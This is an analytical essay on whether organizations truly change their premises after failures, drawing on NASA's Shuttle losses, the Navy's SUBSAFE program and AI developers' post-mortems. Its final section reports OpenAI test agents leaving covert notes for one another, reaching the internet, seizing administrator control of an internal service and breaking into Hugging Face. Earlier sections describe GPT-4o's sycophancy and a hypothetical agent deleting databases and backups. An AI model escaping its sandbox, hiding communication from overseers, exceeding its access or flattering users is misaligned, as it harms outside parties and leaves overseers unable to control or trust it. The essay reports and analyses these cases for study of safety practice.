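The Board started from the Shuttle's design requirements, which prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew or the vehicle. Of the 79 missions with photographs, 65 showed foam loss. The Board then traced how NASA had handled these losses in its records. Under NASA's rules, an "In-Flight Anomaly" was a problem that staff had to resolve, or prove harmless, before the next launch. In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the point where the tank joins the orbiter. Staff closed the anomaly once they had repaired the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles, and the launch documents did not mention correcting the cause. In 1992, for the first time, NASA launched a mission while a foam anomaly from the previous one was still open. In October 2002 another large piece came off the same ramp and gouged the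 insulation on a booster. Managers had classified every earlier loss they knew of from that ramp as an anomaly, but they declined to classify this one. They assigned an "action" instead and let its deadline slip past the next two launches, the second of which was Columbia's.

Two slides from a review on October 31, 2002 gave these reasons for continuing to fly: the ramp's design had not changed, workers with more than 20 years' experience had applied the foam, and 112 flights had passed without dangerous damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the design had changed and that the workers' experience did not make another loss less likely. NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramps would not shed foam. It had counted only the 61 flights since the previous loss it knew of, and had given the right ramp the same chance of shedding as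 the left, though nobody had ever seen the right one shed. The Board counted seven losses from the left ramp in 72 flights with adequate pictures, or about 10 percent.

While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, reread the October slides and wrote to the program manager, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the review, and neither had questioned the rationale there.

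Several employees told the Board, without being asked, about February 19, 2004, the launch date for a section of the Space Station called Node 2, but senior managers denied any undue schedule pressure. The Board therefore looked at the charts that program managers showed NASA's administrator every month. More than half of the slides typically concerned the days of margin left before that launch, which was still over a year away. One chart listed reduced structural inspections among the ways to regain time. Headquarters had even sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. In a December 2002 slide, managers estimated that the launch would most probably take place between March 19 and April 19, but they kept February 19 as the target.

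The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also compared the safety organization's description with its funding and authority. The headquarters safety office had never received the direct authority that the Rogers Commission recommended, and safety staff depended on the programs they oversaw for funding. NASA kept a list of 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the orbiter and its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of these waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. NASA told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Board found that this "did not reflect reality". The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that the Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told Congress that the safety organization was "on paper, perfect", with nothing underneath.

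NASA grounded the fleet when it classed a problem as serious, such as the engine cracks it found in 2002, so it did not simply put schedule before safety. The Board uncovered a narrower premise, that a recurring flaw is safe to fly with if it has not yet caused a disaster. This premise belongs to *e* in the notation used earlier, the rule for what counts as an error. Each safe landing made the foam loss look more normal, much as lucky escapes misled people in the near-miss experiments.

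The Board described NASA's culture as having "remained intact" after Challenger, but also wrote that managers had undone the reforms over time. These accounts differ, and there is some evidence for the second. In December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, debris hit Atlantis, and mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. In 2003 managers declined to request pictures of Columbia's wing from orbit. Columbia carried no robot arm on that flight, but there were other ways of getting an image.

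The investigators knew the outcome, which makes warning signs easier to pick out. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described the acceptance of such flaws before Challenger as the "normalization of deviance". According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she also largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, so that chapter doesn't independently confirm her theory. But the dates, slides and waivers would be the same whoever had written it.

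### Submarines after the Thresher

The Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), his testimony to Congress, is the main account of the Navy's response. Sullivan was responsible for the technical requirements of the resulting program, so he had an obvious interest in presenting it well.

The exact cause of the sinking is unknown. The Navy thinks that a pipe joint failed, that the leak flooded the engine room and shut down the reactor, and that ice then blocked the system that should have brought the submarine to the surface. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on a "not-to-delay vessel basis", and found that 14 percent were substandard. At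 that rate, more than 400 of the joints would have been bad.

No document in the testimony states the old premise, but the inspection implies it was that a submarine could go to sea unless somebody had shown that it shouldn't, and that checks had to fit the timetable. The Navy immediately restricted how deep its submarines could dive, created a new program called SUBSAFE within two months, and issued the certification rules in December 1963. SUBSAFE reversed the old premise. Certification now requires "objective quality evidence", such as weld records, test results and the signature of the person who did the work. Without it a submarine cannot receive certification, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". NASA's slide about its experienced foam workers would not have met that standard.

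Three offices must take part in certifying a submarine, and each can halt the process. One manages the submarine program, including its cost and schedule; another sets technical standards; the third handles safety and audits. SUBSAFE's rules apply to design, materials, fabrication and testing, for both new submarines and those in service. They are deliberately limited to keeping water out and getting back to the surface, and other programs cover fire, weapons and reactors.

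The premise came under strain. The Navy ordered a thorough evaluation of its submarine safety program in 1984 and set up an independent safety office in 1985. That office's audits found discrepancies. A senior review group then joined the inquiry, and the loss of Challenger made the work more urgent. The reviews found complacency "fostered by past success" and standards that people were beginning to treat as goals. In 2003 the Navy still required annual training in which staff heard a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The Naval Sea Systems Command describes the program as still in use.

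Sullivan reported that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the following 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion, in 1968. The Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and the evidence suggests that the program would not have saved her anyway. At the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in those 40 years. The chance of one or none would have been roughly 1 in 40,000, so something had clearly changed.

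It is harder to show that SUBSAFE caused the whole drop in losses. The earlier total includes sinkings from causes that the program does not address. The U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher (SSN-593)* reports that a steamer rammed and sank the S-51 in 1925 and a Coast Guard destroyer rammed and sank the S-4 in 1927. Submarines also changed a great deal over those decades, and losses may have been falling before 1963, which a single total for 48 years would hide. The testimony does not give the number of submarines, the time they spent at sea, or how uncertified submarines fared over the same years. The evidence that the Navy's premise changed comes from its rules and conduct, and would be just as good if the program had prevented only two or three sinkings.

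### The six tests

**The old premise is on record.** Without a dated record, an organization can describe its former beliefs in whatever way makes its reform look largest. The Board could trace NASA's drift because it had the original requirement and the successive classifications of foam. The Navy's old premise has to be inferred from an inspection, which is weaker evidence.

**The new rule contradicts the old premise.** There must be some case that the old premise allows and the new rule forbids. For SUBSAFE, a sound weld with no paperwork is such a case. The redesigned booster joint contradicted nothing that NASA believed about recurring flaws. Truly's remark contradicted the old premise only in words, since planners went on assuming that a Shuttle could be ready at or near any date they set.

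**The new rule covers cases unlike the failure.** Redesigning the rubber seal that failed on Challenger did nothing about the foam that damaged Columbia. A rule about flaws that violate the design would have covered both. SUBSAFE covers more than brazed joints, and the Navy has applied it to submarines with computerized steering, which did not exist in 1963.

**A changed premise makes an organization do worse by its old goal.** After Challenger, a White House advisory committee put the cost of NASA's recovery at $12 billion, including a replacement orbiter. But this was mostly for repair, and an organization that wanted to resume exactly as before would have had to spend it too. The losses that matter come from following the new rule, and they recur, as when a shipyard holds back a finished submarine because a test record is missing. For an AI developer, such a loss might be a launch that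 slips while a rival's goes ahead.

**A changed premise lasts when pressure returns.** The Node 2 deadline put this pressure on NASA's reforms, and most of them failed. The Navy's standards also began to slip, but in the 1980s its own auditors and reviewers noticed the drift. A fairer test is therefore whether someone inside the organization has the job and the power to notice a lapse, since perfect compliance is too much to ask.

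**The failure prompted the change.** The timing of the change and the Navy's use of the Thresher in training make it fairly clear that the submarine's loss prompted it. After Challenger, the largest change of premise was arguably President Reagan's decision that NASA would stop launching private satellites. The accident prompted that decision, but the President imposed it, so it is weak evidence of what NASA itself had learned. The drug laws passed after thalidomide raise a similar question about who learned what.

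| Test | Evidence that would satisfy it | What could fake it | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old premise on record | Dated documents or repeated decisions from before the failure | A premise reconstructed later; an official policy that staff ignored | Investigators with access to files; outsiders, if the organization published its reasoning |
| New rule contradicts it | A case where the old rule permits something and the new one forbids it | Waivers, exceptions, or "requirements" that work as goals | Anyone, for the published text; auditors or regulators, for the waivers |
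| Covers unlike cases | Decisions about other products or hazards that follow the rule | Broad wording that staff apply only to the original fault | Staff and auditors; outsiders, sometimes, from later incidents |
| Costs something | A delay, lost sale or canceled feature that the rule caused | Repair costs; a delay that would have happened anyway | Managers and finance staff; investigators who can see the original schedule |
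| Lasts under pressure | Compliance, or prompt correction of lapses, when a deadline or rival makes the rule inconvenient | A quiet period; breaches that nobody reports | Auditors who return years later; current and former staff |
| Failure prompted it | Drafts and minutes that lead from the failure to the rule | A plan already under way; an order from outside | Investigators with internal records; participants in interviews |

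An organization can revise a premise and still fail some of the tests, because the better rule may require no sacrifice or pressure may not return for ten years. Passing all the tests is strong evidence that the premise changed, but failing one is mostly inconclusive unless the failure is a clear reversal such as NASA's.

### Why apologies and new offices count for little

How much a piece of evidence should move an observer depends on how much more likely it is if the premise changed than if it didn't:

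weight = P(evidence | premise changed) / P(evidence | premise unchanged)

After a public disaster, almost any organization will apologize, appoint a team and publish new rules, so these responses are weak evidence that it has changed a premise. Suppose that 95 percent of organizations that changed a premise respond this way, and 90 percent of those that did not. The ratio of the two rates is about 1.06, so an observer who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the premise had changed should raise that to 10.5 percent. Now suppose that an organization gives up a valuable launch date to obey its new rule, and that 60 percent of changed organizations would do this but only 10 percent of unchanged ones. The ratio is 6, and the same observer should move from 10 percent to 40 percent. These figures are invented, but with any plausible figures a new team would be weaker evidence than an expensive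 delay.

Even sincere study of a better model may have little effect on an organization's decisions. NASA began comparing its methods with those of the Navy's SUBSAFE program in August 2002, but in October its managers accepted the rationale for flying despite foam loss. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), finished that December, proposed using case studies of NASA and Navy failures in training, and forty Navy staff were at Kennedy Space Center for briefings in the week Columbia launched from there. Managers did not reopen the foam rationale before the launch.

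Repeated recommendations suggest that a premise has not changed. Boehlert, the chairman of the House Science Committee, observed in *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA’s Organizational and Management Challenges* that the Board's advice on organization followed a "well-worn path", since the Rogers Commission and a later assessment team had recommended similar things. If NASA had taken the advice in 1986, the Board would have had much less reason to repeat it. Schedule pressure also returned after Columbia. *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* describes how, three years later, NASA again delivered a redesigned tank to the launch site before finishing the tests that would show whether it was safe, though managers insisted that they would delay the launch if necessary. A critique of NASA's return to flight, published by SpaceRef, complained that mandatory achievements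 had become "goals" when they proved difficult. The Navy had caught the same weakening of requirements in its own program.

### A new variable or another guardrail

Most of the tests take years or require inside access. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) suggest asking, soon after a failure, whether the variables already in use can explain it or a new one is needed. They developed this question for organizations that give written procedures to AI systems, and link it to Argyris and Schön's two loops.

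One example concerns software that picks the largest few items from a long list. Programmers use a certain fast method when the number of items wanted is small compared with the whole list. Suppose they set the limit at 10 percent of the list and the method performs badly at 8 percent. The proportion is still the right variable, and the limit needs to change. But if the method fails because it rearranges the list in place while another program is still using it, no limit on size could prevent the failure. The programmers need a second variable that captures who owns the data and whether this program may alter it.

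Organizations often do neither. They respond to the incident by adding another rule, such as "don't do that again" or "escalate this case", and Li and Zhao call the result guardrail accumulation. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's database and its developer forbids it to delete databases. A month later the agent overwrites a backup, so the developer forbids that too. Then it cancels a cloud account that held the only copy of some records, and the developer forbids that. The developer now has three prohibitions but no way to predict the next accident. Asking whether an action can be undone would have covered all three cases.

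NASA's work on foam looks similar. Engineers drilled vent holes in it, then drilled more, and after a bad flight in 1997 spent nine missions thinning, sanding and venting the foam on one part of the tank. This brought the shedding back down to its usual level, and they closed the anomaly. The missing variable was how well the front edge of the wing would withstand being hit by a large piece of foam, which NASA had never tested. Before Challenger, the missing variable was temperature. Engineers realized in 1985 that they needed data on how cold affected the O-rings, but the work had low priority because managers had already classed O-ring erosion as acceptable.

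However, an organization can add a variable without revising a governing premise. NASA could have added temperature to its launch checklist and still believed that a flaw that had done no harm was safe. An organization can also revise a goal without adding a variable, for example by tightening a limit because it has decided to give safety more weight. The question is most useful for finding failures that deserve a closer look, and the six tests can then show whether a premise changed.

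Li and Zhao also warn against concluding too early that no variable is missing. Even if the existing variables explain 50 incidents in a row, the chance that the next incident will expose a new one could still be as high as 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/50)). This calculation assumes that the incidents are independent, that conditions stay the same, and that people report what goes wrong. Where a permanent record of failures makes staff afraid to add to it, that fear alone stops new variables from appearing, which Li and Zhao call "silence-induced false stability". An AI developer whose incident log has become repetitive would need to rule this out, for instance by asking former employees what they chose not to write down.

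## What AI developers' post-mortems and incident databases show

Outsiders usually learn about an AI developer's failures from journalists or from a post-mortem, the developer's own account of what went wrong and what it plans to change. Neither source was designed to show whether a company had revised a governing premise. However, databases of press reports show how often companies respond in public, and a few post-mortems are detailed enough to check against what the company did next.

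### Few companies respond in public

Sean McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database on the records that American air-accident investigators keep. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes how a product manager planning a video service for children would look up the time YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos and write requirements to prevent a repeat. Specialists investigate air accidents and publish what they find, but the AI database depends mainly on press articles that members of the public submit.

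Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, along with 4,743 attached reports. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports in which a system's developer, or the organization using it, responds publicly to the incident. Only 48 incidents, or 5 percent, had a tagged report. Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports and found that just five were official responses volunteered by the responsible party. Most of the others contained either a spokesperson's answer to a journalist, which often blamed a supplier or the user, or the reactions of victims, parents and legislators.

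The five official responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and Google's statement about its Gemini chatbot, which had drawn racially diverse Nazis. The companies promised to learn and improve, but none explained what it had learned or what it would do differently.

Incidents were no more likely to draw a response when responsibility was known. The same organization had built and operated the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Microsoft responded to the Tay episode with a blog post, but when one of its systems harmed an organization, it opened an investigation within a month. Public agencies also seldom responded. The Detroit police did, changing their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. They added safeguards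 but continued to defend the technology, so they kept their premise that its benefits justify its errors.

These percentages describe only the incidents in the database. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, nearly all the reports are in English, and a handful of editors submitted hundreds of them. Richards and colleagues therefore make no claims about all incidents. They compare similar incidents that did and did not draw a response.

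A missing response is also poor evidence that a company learned nothing. Its engineers may have changed a rule without announcing it, or an announcement may never have reached the database. If companies revised an important rule after 200 of the 962 incidents, and published an account one time in 20 whether or not they revised anything, the database would contain about 48 responses, the same number as if no company had revised a rule. The count shows that companies rarely explain themselves, so outsiders cannot check what they learned.

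### From causes to lessons to actions

Even a full list of incidents would not explain why they happened. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) review how companies, regulators and databases define, monitor, report and analyze AI incidents, and describe the analysis as still nascent. To reconstruct an incident, an investigator needs logs of what the system and its users did, and needs to know who approved the release, what safeguards were in place, what the company changed afterwards and which risks it had assumed. Sidhu and colleagues mention "risk-assumption registers" among the records worth preserving. Such a register would be close to a written list of governing premises, and would largely meet the test that the old premise be on record.

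Most current methods of causal analysis focus on the system. One framework for AI agents traces a failure to system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as malicious text in a web page, and the model's own mistakes, such as misreading a request. An investigator could cover all three without asking why managers thought the agent was ready for use. Regulators' forms may not help much, since the European Commission's draft template for mandatory reports starts with what went wrong with the system and leaves definitive root causes for a later report.

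Software companies have long published post-mortems of their outages, which show some of the steps between finding a cause and changing a practice. Sillito and Pope (2024), in *Learning From Lessons Learned*, analyzed 13 incident reports from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack, and interviewed seven practitioners. The reports listed 50 lessons, of which 29 came with at least one planned action, such as adding new infrastructure for testing systems under heavy load. The other 21 had none, though staff may have recorded actions elsewhere or meant the lessons as general guidance.

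Teams may also never carry out the actions they plan. One practitioner thought it unreasonable to expect a team to complete everything it planned in a post-mortem, because the plans compete with existing projects. Sillito and Pope describe a team at a large technology company whose report on a failure affecting millions of users included the lesson "configuration is code", meaning that changing a setting needs as much care as changing a program. The engineers agreed that they had fixed particular settings but that the organization had not really learned the lesson. They sketched a tool that would make the lesson part of everyone's work, and one of them sent the design to management, but five years later nobody had started building it.

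Incidents do sometimes lead to deeper change. After six related incidents, one company in the sample put reliability "above all else", ahead of new features, which changed how it weighted its goals. But most of the reports dealt with each incident separately, and in one the company promised only not to make the same mistakes twice. The study is small and preliminary, and none of its findings are specific to AI. It is still a useful warning about AI developers' post-mortems, because the companies it covers had more practice at writing them than AI developers have.

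### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI published the fullest post-mortem of a chatbot's behavior after Richards and colleagues had collected their data. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised nearly everything they wrote, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback from users. The programmer Simon Willison thought this account "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one OpenAI published three days later, which he compared to a good post-mortem of an outage (Willison 2025).

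OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained its updates by scoring the model's answers on several weighted reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

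A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings have 20 percent of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.72 overall and the flattering one 0.66, so training favors the candid answer. A second change, which also passed its own trial, then moves another 20 percent of the weight to a signal that scores the two answers the same way users' ratings do. The candid answer now scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72, a reversal that testing each change separately would not reveal.

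Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and general usefulness. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, and the company used its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception mainly to track progress. Experienced staff also tried the model by hand, which OpenAI informally called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to some users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of other users.

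The automated tests looked good and users liked the update, but some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophantic behavior. Managers chose to rely on the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, which OpenAI called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. That night, staff edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

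Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported details that OpenAI had left out. For their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. According to four of them, users in the A/B test were more likely to return each day to the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI had written that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an office messaging channel to discuss it. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, but it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

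### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

The decision to launch rested on the premises that a model serves people well if they prefer it in a trial and keep coming back to it, and that a chatbot's personality is no reason to stop a release. OpenAI described its old process only after the failure, but its managers' earlier decision to override their own testers is good evidence of the theory-in-use.

The new rule contradicts the second premise. OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality problems based on testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, OpenAI should not have released the April update. OpenAI challenged the first premise less strongly. It wrote that it should interpret users' feedback more carefully, and it planned to give more weight to their long-term satisfaction. Feedback remained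 one of the reward signals, whereas the invented company in the first section dropped approval from its release rule.

The promise was broad enough to cover failures unlike flattery, and OpenAI later acted consistently with it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal access to a model after it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to pass tests of its behavior before staff could use it widely. But OpenAI attributed the stricter rules to the Hugging Face incident and the model's hacking ability, so they are weak evidence that the lesson of April 2025 had spread.

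During the rollback, OpenAI had its first chance to give up technical gains for a less flattering model, but it kept the March version to preserve them. In August 2025 it accepted a tradeoff when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less but which many users complained was cold. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers but kept GPT-5 as the standard model. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite more protests. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, according to Fortune (2026), so OpenAI gave up little by retiring it.

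Pressure returned within six months. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December Sam Altman, the chief executive, went further and declared a "code red". In his memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and for first place on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). GPT-4o had looked very successful by a similar measure. Executives also overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the next model, though the Journal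 did not report that the employees' concerns were about its behavior.

OpenAI did not simply return to its old practice. It told the Journal that it had adjusted training to keep users' feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback against expert review. The models' behavior supports this to some extent, since flattery fell and stayed lower even when the company was worried about growth. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's figure that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, and cites outside studies in which later models handled delusional or distressed users better than GPT-4o had.

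But better tests and a smaller weight on one reward signal could fully explain a lower rate of flattery. The promise concerned launches, and neither newspaper describes a launch that OpenAI held back because testers disliked the model's personality. OpenAI seems to have changed a limit by deciding that some behavior is unacceptable however much users enjoy it. It did not give up the premise that people's preferences and return visits show that ChatGPT is good for them, which regained much of its influence when Google became a threat.

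The April failure prompted the promise, which OpenAI published a week after the update went out. The later improvements to the safety of its models had several possible causes. OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy before April, and then sped up that work. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT had revealed the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide before taking his own life, sued the company.

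### Grok and the people who edited its instructions

OpenAI at least named a decision its managers had got wrong. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave narrower explanations for several failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025. Grok replies publicly to posts on X, Musk's social network, so its mistakes spread quickly.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt in the early morning and bypassed the usual review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the replies around the clock.

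On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology four days later, xAI traced the posts to an update of the code that supplied the bot's instructions. The update had been live for 16 hours. xAI stressed that the underlying language model was not at fault. By experimenting with the instructions, staff found that the lines responsible included ones telling Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. As a result, Grok had echoed extremists when it replied to them. xAI removed the code and reworked the system.

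This was a competent diagnosis of the text, and publishing the prompts was an improvement because it let outsiders check part of what the company told them. But in its May reforms, xAI assumed that the danger came from employees who evaded review. xAI never described the July update as unauthorized, and if it went through the normal process, stricter review of who could make a change would not have stopped it. The round-the-clock monitoring didn't prevent 16 hours of such posts either.

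xAI left two premises largely unexamined. One was that the company could try out new instructions on a public account with a huge audience and repair the harm afterwards. The other was that Grok should be provocative and engaging. xAI came close to questioning this second premise when it admitted that the wish to engage users had led Grok away from its "core values", but it treated the problem as one of wording. It also did not discuss whether a model that praises Hitler after a few lines of bad instructions needs different training.

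The later responses were similar. In January 2026, after users had prompted Grok to undress women in photographs and post the results, the company first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made the abuse less common but did not forbid it. It was only after governments objected that the company announced Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. That set a new limit on what Grok could do for users, but it is hard to credit the company with arriving at it on its own.

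### Anthropic's degraded answers

Some failures may only require correcting the fault. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, complained that its answers had worsened, and some suspected the company of secretly cutting quality to save computing power. Anthropic denied doing so in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and attributed the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that deliver Claude's answers.

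The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different version of the service. On August 5 it affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic later raised that share to 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31. The second fault was a wrong setting on some servers, which could make Thai or Chinese characters appear in an answer to an English question. The third was a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. A language model produces text one small piece at a time by choosing among the most likely next pieces, and the bug sometimes removed the most likely piece from the list.

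Anthropic's tests had missed all three faults. The faults affected different servers at different rates, so the complaints seemed inconsistent, and Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, which kept its test scores up. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the problem. People often notice faults before automated monitors do. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

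Anthropic corrected the routing and the settings, and it replaced the fast, approximate method of choosing the next piece of text with an exact one, at a small loss of efficiency. It also planned more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve the public. Running tests continuously changes what the company can recognize as an error, and it revises the assumption that checks before and during a release will reveal any loss of quality, though that assumption is fairly minor. Nothing in the episode showed that Anthropic had the wrong goal, or that the people who released the changes had ignored a warning to meet a deadline. The company had promised consistent quality and failed to deliver it because of bugs, so finding the bugs and improving the tests was a proportionate response.

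This judgment depends on Anthropic's own description of the causes. If managers had known about the faults and left them in place to save money, the same repairs would have concealed a bad premise. An outsider could gain some confidence in the description from its technical detail, which other engineers could partly check, and from the later drop in complaints. A second, similar episode would be more informative, because it would show whether the new tests caught the fault before users did.

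### What companies leave out of their own accounts

Companies choose which failures to write about. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all published these explanations after users had noticed the problem, when saying nothing would also have been embarrassing. A fault that engineers found first, or that harmed people who never connected it with a chatbot, is much less likely to get a post-mortem. The published cases come only from companies willing to publish, and they probably overrepresent failures that are easy to see, such as absurd praise or stray Thai characters. These may be easier to repair than slow effects on people's beliefs or relationships.

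Lawyers have reason to worry about candid post-mortems, because plaintiffs could use a public admission that staff had foreseen the danger. By October 2026 OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits over harm that people attributed to GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. People who worked on the model told the Journal that some employees had warned early on that relying too heavily on users' feedback could make it unsafe. Neither of OpenAI's 2025 posts mentions these warnings. The company may have had other reasons for leaving them out, and the first of the family's suits came months later. But whether anyone had challenged the premise before the failure is among the most useful things an investigator could learn, and a company has little to gain from publishing it.

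Published accounts also usually omit the options that managers rejected. OpenAI was unusually open in explaining that it could have held the update back and why it hadn't. But a reader of its posts would have thought that the rollback solved the problem, and not known that the company could have restored an older version that was less flattering but weaker at mathematics and coding. That choice shows what OpenAI was willing to give up for its new rule better than its promise does. xAI did not explain whether anyone had proposed testing Grok's new instructions privately first, so readers cannot tell whether its managers rejected the idea or never thought of it.

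A company can also use a post-mortem to defend a premise that the failure called into question. Richards and colleagues make this criticism of Microsoft's account of Tay, in which the company wrote that, after trials with smaller groups, Twitter was the "logical place" to meet a massive number of users. Many people would accept that a company should widen its trials gradually, but that does not mean the next step should be a public network where anyone could teach the chatbot to be racist. Microsoft presented the two as one idea, which made the release look like the normal way to learn. Its promise to do better left open whether it would release the next chatbot in the same way.

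## The Hugging Face incident of 2026: what OpenAI changed at each stage

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own with software tools. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

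OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, dates the main events to the minute, starting in April. It also discloses two earlier occasions when OpenAI staff saw part of the problem and the work continued. An observer can use these dates to ask what people knew at each stage, what they changed and which premises they kept.

### Warnings in May and June

In May, some agents in training were given tasks they could not complete because they could not reach the files they needed. They began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and by May 26 some had used the same service to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board and also saw disallowed internet access. The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know about the board. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*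 (2026), which accompanied the technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

On June 27, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator-level control of the service on the evening of June 26, but OpenAI did not discover this until July 5.

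OpenAI has not explained the advice. The staff may have mistaken an agent scanning a network during a hacking test for a capable model doing its task. Their rule for what counts as an error (*e* in the earlier notation) may have covered crashes and invalid scores, but not what agents did outside their tasks. Or they may have recognized a breach and thought it harmless because it was still inside the company. Each explanation involves a different premise, so a reform aimed at one might leave the other in place.

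DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The exchange, which the Times saw, suggests that a release schedule helped to keep the premise in place, as the Node 2 deadline did at NASA, though it does not show that the executives knew about the message board. An OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company took all security concerns seriously and recognized "a need to move faster".

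### The repair of July 5 to 7

Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the package service. Responders investigating the next day found that agents had administrator-level control of it and had created an unauthorized account. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next two days, staff launched a rebuilt version, removed a password that many test machines had shared, and blocked the flaw that the agents had used to gain control. They also reported the flaw to the service's developer. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

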